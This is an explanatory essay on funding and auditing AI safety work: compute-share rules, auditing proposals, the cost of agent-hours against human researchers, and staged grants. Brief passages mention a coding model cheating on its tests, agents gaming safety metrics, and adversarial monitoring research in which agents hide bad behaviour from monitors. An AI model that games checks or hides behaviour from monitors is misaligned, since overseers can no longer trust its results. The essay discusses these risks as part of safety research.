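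As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable figure for the share of its computing power, staff or AI labour that goes to safety. OpenAI's published measurements of its agents cover how many research tasks they finish and how long they work, but not what the tasks are for.

### Why a required share is hard to audit

Wiblin suggested on 80,000 Hours that governments could require companies to spend most of their computing power on safety, or at least on something other than AI that improves itself. Companies could also agree among themselves to spend half on safety. If every rival moved half its agents to safety work, none would fall behind the others. But each would gain by quietly moving its agents back, so somebody would have to check that companies were keeping to the agreement. Cotra thinks such an agreement would probably run into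 competition law, though governments might make an exception or do the coordinating themselves. She also thinks a law requiring companies to spend half on safety would be difficult to write and enforce. Inspectors would have to ask each team leader what the team was working on and understand the answer well enough to classify it, and regulators do not yet have people with that much technical knowledge.

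Suppose a company has AI agents train a coding model to stop cheating on the tests that check its programs. The safety team wants this because a stronger model with the same habit could deceive people about more important things, and the product team wants it because customers will pay more for a coding model that really finishes its tasks. An inspector could read all the code and data and still not know whether to classify the project as safety research or product development, because both teams would have run the same experiments.

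Suppose the company uses 1,000 units of computing power for research. It spends 50 on audits and other work that makes no model more capable, 50 on the coding model, and the remaining 900 on pure capabilities research. Its safety share depends on the rule for counting mixed work, such as the coding model. The strictest rule in the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking what companies do with their chips.

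| Rule for mixed work | How the project counts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that makes models safer is safety work | Safety | 10% |
| Work that serves both purposes equally is capabilities work (Anthropic) | Depends on which purpose the company thinks it serves more | 5% or 10% |
| Work with any positive effect on capabilities is capabilities work (Dean and Larsen) | Capabilities | 5% |

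If the law required 8%, the company would comply under the first rule but not under the last. A generous rule encourages companies to relabel capabilities work as safety work, while a strict one excludes much of the research on honesty and scalable oversight, on which safety may depend. Under any of these rules, a company could also raise its share by running pointless experiments, and a conceptual breakthrough that needed hardly any chips would add almost nothing to it.

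Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job on their chips, recording who started it and what code and data it used. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category, and an independent auditor would verify them. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing power labelled as non-capabilities went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would include some of that work about 96% of the time. Splitting the mislabelled work into smaller projects would not lower that chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the work from its description.

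Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they believe that with further measures auditors could keep the error to about 6% even then. If they mean 6% of all computing power, auditors could confirm the change Dean and Larsen have in mind, in which capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Auditors could not reliably measure a small safety share, though. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not slowed down, research outside capabilities gets only 4%, so an auditor could not tell whether the company had doubled that research or stopped it.

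### Publishing the share and raising it early

Cotra would rather have companies report honestly how they divide human labour, internal AI labour and fine-tuning effort (further training of an existing model) between safety and capabilities. She also hopes they will increase the share of AI labour for safety as their agents improve, so that they do not need a huge jump in crunch time. A company that starts at 12% can reach 50% in two years if it raises the share by about a fifth of its current level every quarter. Outsiders would notice a missed increase long before the labour became critical, and the company would learn along the way which safety projects can use more agents.

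Publication works only if companies do not try to improve the published figure without improving the research. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosures in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial reports. Executives would then have a reason to make sure their staff had classified the work correctly.

As a first step, Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly and let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor them. It says it would expect the numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on slowing down, which fits Cotra's view that competition affects how companies divide their labour. But Anthropic does not appear to have committed to spending a rising share of its labour on safety, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes the company's recent measures as experiments rather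 than permanent commitments.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to study how an AI company should divide its computing power. Gan finds that the company loses little by committing to a constant share for safety in advance, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This helps answer companies that might object that they cannot sensibly fix a share before they know how much safety research will achieve. The exception matters, though, because the safety research that agents do best often resembles capabilities research.

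### The plan as a reason not to slow down

Some critics worry less that companies will break their promise to put AI labour on safety than that the promise will help them avoid restrictions in the meantime. A government that believes AI will solve the safety problem may see no need to restrict it. Carlsmith accepts that companies could use the idea as cover, but replies that people should judge whether an idea is right separately from what happens when it spreads. He argues that if automating safety research is a good plan, its supporters should say so and find other ways to limit the misuse.

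He also takes complacency seriously. He says people will still have a great deal to do, especially before automation, and he wants detailed accounts of how to hand work over responsibly instead of a plan that ends with "and then the AIs will solve our problems". His answer to the charge of distraction is weaker. He does not work out how to divide effort between automated safety research and restraint, but says the research deserves at least a substantial share and is therefore not a distraction. Two worthwhile projects can still compete for the same officials and public attention, and companies will find it easier to support the one that lets them keep developing AI.

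The worst case is that the company's promise prevents a slowdown and the company then breaks the promise. Suppose a government drops a plan to delay a new system for a year because the company says it will put half its agents on safety. If the company later assigns 0.1%, the public has lost the year and received almost nothing. One remedy is to make permission depend on safety results. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants regulators to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved correspondingly. Regulators would not have to define the share of labour that counts as safety work, but they would have to judge how safe a powerful system is, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

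In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely, calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", and wants the industry to slow down instead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, and that this makes others race too. The good example Anthropic sets could justify racing if its safety standard were high enough, but Zvi considers the standard "woefully inadequate".

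### Slowing down by moving the labour

Cotra thinks that redirecting AI labour and slowing AI development complement each other. Nearly all AI labour goes into making AI more powerful if companies carry on as usual, and none does in a complete pause. Redirection covers the range in between, and it also gives people a way to use the extra time from a pause. Carlsmith wants both too, because rushing all the safety research while AI capabilities grow rapidly would be very dangerous, even with good automated researchers.

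If crunch time would otherwise last one year, Cotra would like to stretch it to ten or twenty. She prefers this to stopping for ten years and then restarting, because she thinks gradual progress is safer than a pause followed by a sudden advance. But she also says that people who think hard about how to use a pause may often decide to develop AI a little further first, for instance to get agents that are better at biological defence. The critics could reasonably reply that every company could use this reasoning to justify continuing, because it will find some defensive skill its next model might have.

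Some recent policy proposals define a slowdown to include redirecting resources. The think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. Once research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from it to either safety and resilience or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise asked for slower progress on capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and added that people must use the extra time wisely. Anthropic is using the six-week delay in November to move staff to safety, which is a small example of such redirection.

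Companies could get some of the AI labour for safety research by serving customers less, instead of taking it all from capabilities research. In Gan's model, they can move computing power from either use, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Cutting capabilities research as well improves these results by no more than one percentage point. The figures depend on the assumption that safety research produces knowledge that reduces the danger, so doubts about the Checking premise still apply. The approach would also cost companies revenue, and if Cotra is right about competition, they would probably be slow to give it up.

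Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period would both slow capabilities research and direct labour to safety. Diario TI reports that for 60 to 90 days after a company had a much more capable model, it could not use that model to help develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. But the proposed exemption for safety work would make the problem of classification more serious, because a company that could call its work on the coding model safety research could keep using its newest agents to improve the next model throughout the waiting period.

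## AI labour compared with more human researchers

The Allocation premise also requires that AI labour on safety does not displace something better, and a foundation could spend the same money on human researchers. Chen and colleagues estimate that one of their agents costs roughly $4 an hour, so the foundation's million hours would cost about $4 million. At the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, that money would employ about 13 people for a year. This is far less than a million hours of work, but hiring the 13 people would be the better use of the money if agents already produce more than anyone can direct or check.

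### How many safety researchers there are

The most detailed recent count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety and 500 on other safety work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to data since 2010 shows the technical group growing by 21% a year. At that rate it would reach about 730 in 2026 and double in a little under four years.

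The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety, so it includes some who do other work and misses researchers elsewhere who never describe their work as safety. The author estimated most staff numbers from the organisations' websites. In the comments, a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI said his group had about 18 technical researchers, not 10. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

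The growth rate of 21% a year is probably too low. According to a reply under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the model uses the same staff number for an organisation in every year since its founding, which makes the field look larger in its early years than it was. The count, which includes 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, is also out of date for the big companies. In November 2026, Anthropic transferred nearly as many staff as the whole technical field would gain in a year at 21%, though not all of them to safety research.

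### What it takes to add one

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of adding a safety researcher. At $150 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $300,000. Salaried researchers may earn less per hour than people on short contracts, but their employers also pay for offices, computing and supervision.

People usually enter the field through a fellowship of three to six months. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's writing on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. One of the largest, MATS, pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors and has 446 alumni, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution,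 a podcast that MATS sponsors. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety.

If the fellows of 2026 did as well, at least 1,600 of them would want jobs in the field, which could not take them all. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. Money for another junior salary does not add supervisors, and someone who starts a fellowship today may need years before they can supervise others.

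MATS trains researchers and asks for donations, so it benefits if funders think the field needs more researchers. But its finding weakens the case for fellowships, since it suggests that the field already has more junior researchers than it can use. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, partly from the same interviews. It adds that research managers are especially hard to find, and that a good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. A funder might therefore add capacity faster by recruiting experienced managers from other fields than by paying for another fellowship.

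### What an agent-hour costs

The $4 an hour in Chen and colleagues' comparison is the price of running the agent's own model. A full project, in which five agents worked for 48 hours and tried about 150 methods, would therefore cost about $960. A single human idea took up to eight hours and cost up to $1,200. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average, at a cost of about $170 for a team of five.

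The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that train and test the models. Each method took about half an hour of training on one advanced chip and up to about half an hour of testing. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour, 150 methods would add as much as $450 to the $960.

It also leaves out the people who set up the experiment and checked the benchmarks. At $150 an hour, 1.6 minutes of a person's time for each agent-hour costs $4, as much as the agent does. Ten minutes would bring the total to $29 per agent-hour, $25 of it for the person.

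Agents cost more per hour in two other experiments. Wen and colleagues' total works out at $22.50 an agent-hour, including the computing for their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent $3,000 in just over two days, or around $60 an hour excluding chips, and produced a paper with no novel contribution. An agent was cheaper per hour than a person in all three cases, but the hourly price is a poor guide to the price of a useful result.

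### Substitutes and complements

Two kinds of labour are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each needs the other to be useful. AI labour can start as a substitute for human researchers and become a complement as it grows. The model below is only an illustration.

Suppose that a share *r* of research needs people, who might choose the question and judge the result, and that agents can do the rest. Let *H* be human labour and *A* be AI labour, both in researcher-equivalents, so that one unit of AI labour does as much as one full-time researcher. Output is then the smaller of

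*H*/*r* and *A*/(1 − *r*).

With 600 people and *r* = 0.2, *H*/*r* is 3,000, so the field can do at most 3,000 researchers' worth of work. Reaching that limit takes 0.8 × 3,000 = 2,400 units of AI labour. Beyond that point, more AI labour adds nothing, but an extra person adds 1/0.2 = 5 researchers' worth of work by putting idle agents to work.

In the formula, people do only their own share of the work. But while agents are scarce, people can do the agents' share too. Output is then *H* + *A* until it reaches the same limit of 3,000 (600 + 2,400). Up to that limit, a unit of AI labour and a researcher each add one unit of output, so a funder should pay for whichever is cheaper. Beyond it, more AI labour adds nothing, so a funder should pay only for more researchers.

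If agents improve until *r* is 0.02, the limit rises to 30,000, but reaching it takes 29,400 units of AI labour, about twelve times as much as before. If the field still has only 2,400 units of AI labour, output stays at 3,000 and an extra person adds one unit of output. If it has more than 29,400, an extra person adds 50.

| Share of research that needs people | Most that 600 people can achieve | AI labour needed to reach it | What an extra person adds beyond that |
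|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,200 | 600 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 30,000 | 29,400 | 50 |

Better agents can therefore make people more valuable, as long as agents are plentiful and cannot do everything. If *r* reached zero, the limit would disappear and an extra person would again add one unit, which an agent could probably supply for much less.

The model also suggests how to divide a budget. Each hour of output takes *r* hours from a person and 1 − *r* hours from agents, if one agent-hour does the work of one human hour. With people at $150 an hour, the best share of the budget for AI labour is as follows:

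| Share of research that needs people | Agents at $4 an hour | Agents at $22.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 38% |
| 0.02 | 57% | 88% |

As agents get cheaper, they should get a smaller share of the budget, because their part of the work costs less while the human part costs the same. The gap between $4 and $150 an hour is therefore a poor argument for spending most of a budget on agents. At $22.50 an hour, AI labour should get more than half the budget only if *r* is below about 13%. At $4 an hour, *r* would have to be below 2.6%.

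### How much of the work still needs people

Nobody appears to have measured *r* for safety research, but the experiments allow a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues' agents needed very little human help once they had started, and much of the human work was checking the benchmarks beforehand. Suppose a project uses five benchmarks, and a person spends two minutes on each of the 50 or so examples and answers that the team read per benchmark. That is about eight hours of human work for 240 agent-hours. If an agent-hour is worth a researcher's hour, *r* is about 0.03. If an agent takes seven hours to do what a person does in one, *r* is about 0.2. Neither figure includes the work spent on rejected benchmarks or on designing the software, although later projects could reuse the software.

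In that study, the agents did no better when they started from human ideas, so the human share of the work may not include choosing a direction when results can be scored well. Work without such a score probably needs people more. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If people had to redo the other 54% from scratch, *r* for such tasks would be at least 0.54, but a person can often rescue a failed attempt with a little guidance.

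Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed on open-ended questions mainly because they judged their own experiments badly. One hour with a supervisor might have saved six days of work, which would put *r* under 0.01, or the agents might have needed a person to make every important choice. Repeating the experiment with one, five and twenty hours of human advice would give funders a much better estimate of *r*.

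For the moment, 0.02 seems possible for failures that researchers have already described and can test well, while 0.2 looks optimistic for work where researchers must first decide what to measure. A funder who applied one average to the whole field would buy too few agents for the first kind of work and too many for the second.

*H* should also count only people who can do the human share. MATS heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones because they notice when the AI has designed something badly. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. If only 150 of the 600 researchers could direct agents well, the limit at *r* = 0.2 would be 750 units of work instead of 3,000. The other 450 could still run experiments, but agents could do that work instead.

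### What people add besides hours

The organisations MATS interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expect to put more value on "research taste", which is the ability to pick promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. Most of the technical organisations also expect a growing need for people who create new lines of research. These are managers' forecasts from a small set of interviews, but they are consistent with what Kirgis and colleagues found.

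People and AI agents also make different mistakes, so a company can learn more from a few studies by people than from another thousand by agents that share a false assumption. This advantage shrinks if the people take their ideas from agents, or if both people and agents learned the same assumption from the same papers.

People can also be held accountable for their decisions. A researcher who signs a safety assessment can face questions from a regulator or lose their job over it, and one who disagrees with the assessment can refuse to sign and tell the public why. A company can train an agent to raise objections too, but the company controls that training. Keeping some people in safety research is therefore valuable even where agents do the research better.

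Some work also has to start years before it is useful, and Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people can contribute most now by starting it. Her examples include preparing against pathogens and getting the public used to the idea of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow AI progress and direct AI labour to safety. A future AI might work out the details quickly, but officials from both countries would still have to meet and agree to the treaty. She would also like governments to start removing the red tape that keeps them from adopting AI, because she thinks regulators will otherwise be much slower than the companies they regulate.

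AI labour's advantages are speed, scale and cost. A funder can buy ten times as many agent-hours next month and none the month after, which no employer could do with staff. Agents can also work through the night and try approaches that a researcher with only one career would consider too unlikely to work.

Extra agents do not always make the work faster, though. Cotra points out that a deep theoretical problem may take several insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred agents might find the first insight sooner than one would, but none of them could start looking for the second until then. If a solution takes four steps and each step takes at least a month, it will take at least four months however many agents work on it.

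### Moving grants from salaries to AI

Cotra said that more than 80% of grant money at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paid salaries. She expects that AI systems may be "better than most of our human grantees" within a few years. Most of the money should then go to model access or chip rental, for much the same range of work.

She would have the foundation ask grantees to test how much of their work AI can do, and also track its own spending on AI labour separately. The foundation already pays for many grantees' AI subscriptions, and tracking this would show whether the spending was rising in line with what the models can do. If the foundation expected crunch time in six years, for example, it could check each year whether it was on course to spend a large part of its budget on AI by then.

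The foundation's own procedures could make it slow to spend heavily on AI labour. Usually a junior employee finds a grant and persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior, and so on through as many as four layers. Cotra says nobody would trust a junior employee to recommend spending a billion dollars on one kind of automated research, so the foundation would need another procedure, which it had not designed. She also worries that AI might become excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking. The staff would then not see in their daily work how useful it had become, and might hesitate when they should be spending heavily.

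*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, too few to meet the field's needs. This shortage favours AI labour in one respect, because a single decision can commit $100 million to computing, while spending that much on salaries would take hundreds of decisions about people. But it would be dangerous to choose AI labour because the money is easier to spend, and the same few grantmakers would also have to judge whether the AI agents' research was any good.

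Whether Cotra's shift makes sense depends on *r*. In the model above, with agents at $22.50 an hour, a funder should spend most of its money on AI only once people do less than about 13% of the work. Some research on well-described failures may already be below that threshold, but policy work, which also depends on trust and personal contact, probably isn't.

### Whether outsiders can buy the best models

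A foundation that saves its money for crunch time may be unable to buy the AI labour it needs. Cotra describes two ways this could happen. A company with a large lead might keep its best model for itself and sell one that is only slightly better than its rivals' models. Or it might sell its best model at a price few could afford, because computing power used to serve customers cannot also be used to train the next model.

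She expects the market to be fairly open when crunch time begins, because the leading companies have been close together and a company that keeps its best model off the market gives up revenue that its investors want. She is much less sure that the market will stay open. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a company with a small lead will extend it, and may then care more about keeping that lead than about sales.

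Outside researchers already face a mild form of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could not test Fable 5. A company may have good safety reasons for limiting a model's ability to do AI research, but the limit also leaves independent safety groups with weaker research agents than the company can use.

Cotra suggests hedging against high prices by owning assets that gain value when computing becomes scarce. A foundation could buy chips, rent them out in normal times and use them for safety research in crunch time, though it would still need an agreement to run the newest models on them. It could also buy shares in Nvidia, which designs AI chips, or in other companies that would profit. If the price of AI labour tripled, cash would buy a third as many hours as before, while shares that had doubled in value would buy two-thirds as many. Shares would not help if a company refused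 to sell AI labour at any price. They also give a safety funder a financial interest in the industry it may want to slow down.

Human researchers may leave for an AI company that pays more, but no single supplier can withdraw all of them at once.

### Hobbhahn's staged grants

Marius Hobbhahn thinks that powerful AI may be close and that funders should plan to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on safety within two to three years. He supports higher salaries and faster growth for safety organisations, but doubts that these alone could use so much money in time. He designed his staged grants to use the rest.

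1. The first grant might be $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overheads and $3 million for computing. The team and the funder agree in advance on what would justify more. Typically this is a graph with spending on one axis and a measure of safety on the other. One possible measure is the number of clearly misaligned concepts that agents find inside a model, provided a human expert judges the finds to be serious, varied and of high quality.
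2. If the results meet the agreed standard, the funder adds $14 million, of which $10 million is for more computing and $4 million for a larger team. The next standard might be four more points on the graph with little or no sign of diminishing returns.
3. If the graph continues to rise, and the gains still mean more safety rather than a better score, the funder adds $108 million, with $100 million of it for computing. This could follow the second grant within a few months.

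Afterwards the team would publish its methods and help AI companies adopt them, and might scale the work up to $1 billion. Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is one of the most promising areas. One group of agents would hide bad behaviour in records of an AI's work, and another would build monitors to catch it. Both groups would have a score, and each could improve against the other. He discloses that his organisation, Apollo Research, studies monitoring and is building a product around it.

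Agents may learn to raise the measure without improving safety, as Hobbhahn admits. He would look for measures that are harder to game, and says that if every measure for a programme turns out to be gameable, that is useful evidence and the funder should probably end the programme. This is a good answer if somebody notices the gaming. But if the agents found a weakness in the measure that nobody knew about, the funder would see a smoothly rising graph and the rule would release $108 million. The funder would do better to make each payment also depend on a new test, designed by people outside the team after the agents had finished.

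Expert judgement helps and need not cost much. Suppose $3 million of computing finds 300 misaligned concepts and returns do not diminish, so $100 million finds 10,000. Judging them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, which would cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. Finding two or three people good enough to do this for a year may be harder than paying them.

The computing share of the three grants rises from 60% to 93%. The table lists the grants alongside two programmes that Cotra ran at Open Philanthropy from late 2023.

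| Grant or programme | Size | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks for AI agents | $25 million | Research groups building harder and more realistic tests |
| Other evidence of AI's effects | $2–3 million | Surveys, trials and forecasts |
| Hobbhahn's first grant | $5 million | 60% computing |
| Hobbhahn's second grant | $14 million | 71% computing |
| Hobbhahn's third grant | $108 million | 93% computing |

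The third grant is more than four times the size of Cotra's benchmark programme. At $150 an hour for people and $22.50 for agents, it would pay about 27 people for a year and buy 4.4 million agent-hours, or 83 for each hour of human work. In the model, splitting the money this way is right only if people need to do about 1% of the work. A team could plausibly reach 1% in monitoring, where the agents on each side test those on the other. No team is close to that in conceptual research, which Hobbhahn would also fund, and he expects many of those grants to fail at the first stage.

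### When each is the better buy

A funder can often tell whether a team needs more AI labour or another researcher by checking what is holding up its work. If researchers have written down good experiments that nobody has time to run, more agent-hours will help. If finished results are piling up unread, or agents keep trying small variations because nobody has chosen a new question, the money should go to someone who can read the results and choose the next question. Neither option is robustly better, because the choice depends on the team, the agenda and the year.

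The best split between hiring researchers and buying AI labour also depends on when crunch time comes. If it is a year away, a junior researcher who starts training now will not be ready to lead anything, so money for people should go to experienced researchers and managers, and the rest to agents. If it is five years away, the junior researcher may be directing thousands of agents by then, whereas agent-hours bought now can do only what current agents can do. A funder who thinks five years is likely has reason to hire early and save some of the money for better agents, while buying enough agent-hours now to learn how to use them.

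The foundation should not spend its whole $4 million on agents, even for the research that suits them best. That money would pay for more than 4,000 projects. If each needed eight hours of human work to choose and check its benchmarks, the foundation would also need about 17 researchers for a year, at a cost of another $5 million. If the $4 million had to cover both agents and researchers, it would pay for about 440,000 agent-hours and seven researchers, enough for roughly 1,850 projects, leaving out the cost of chips.
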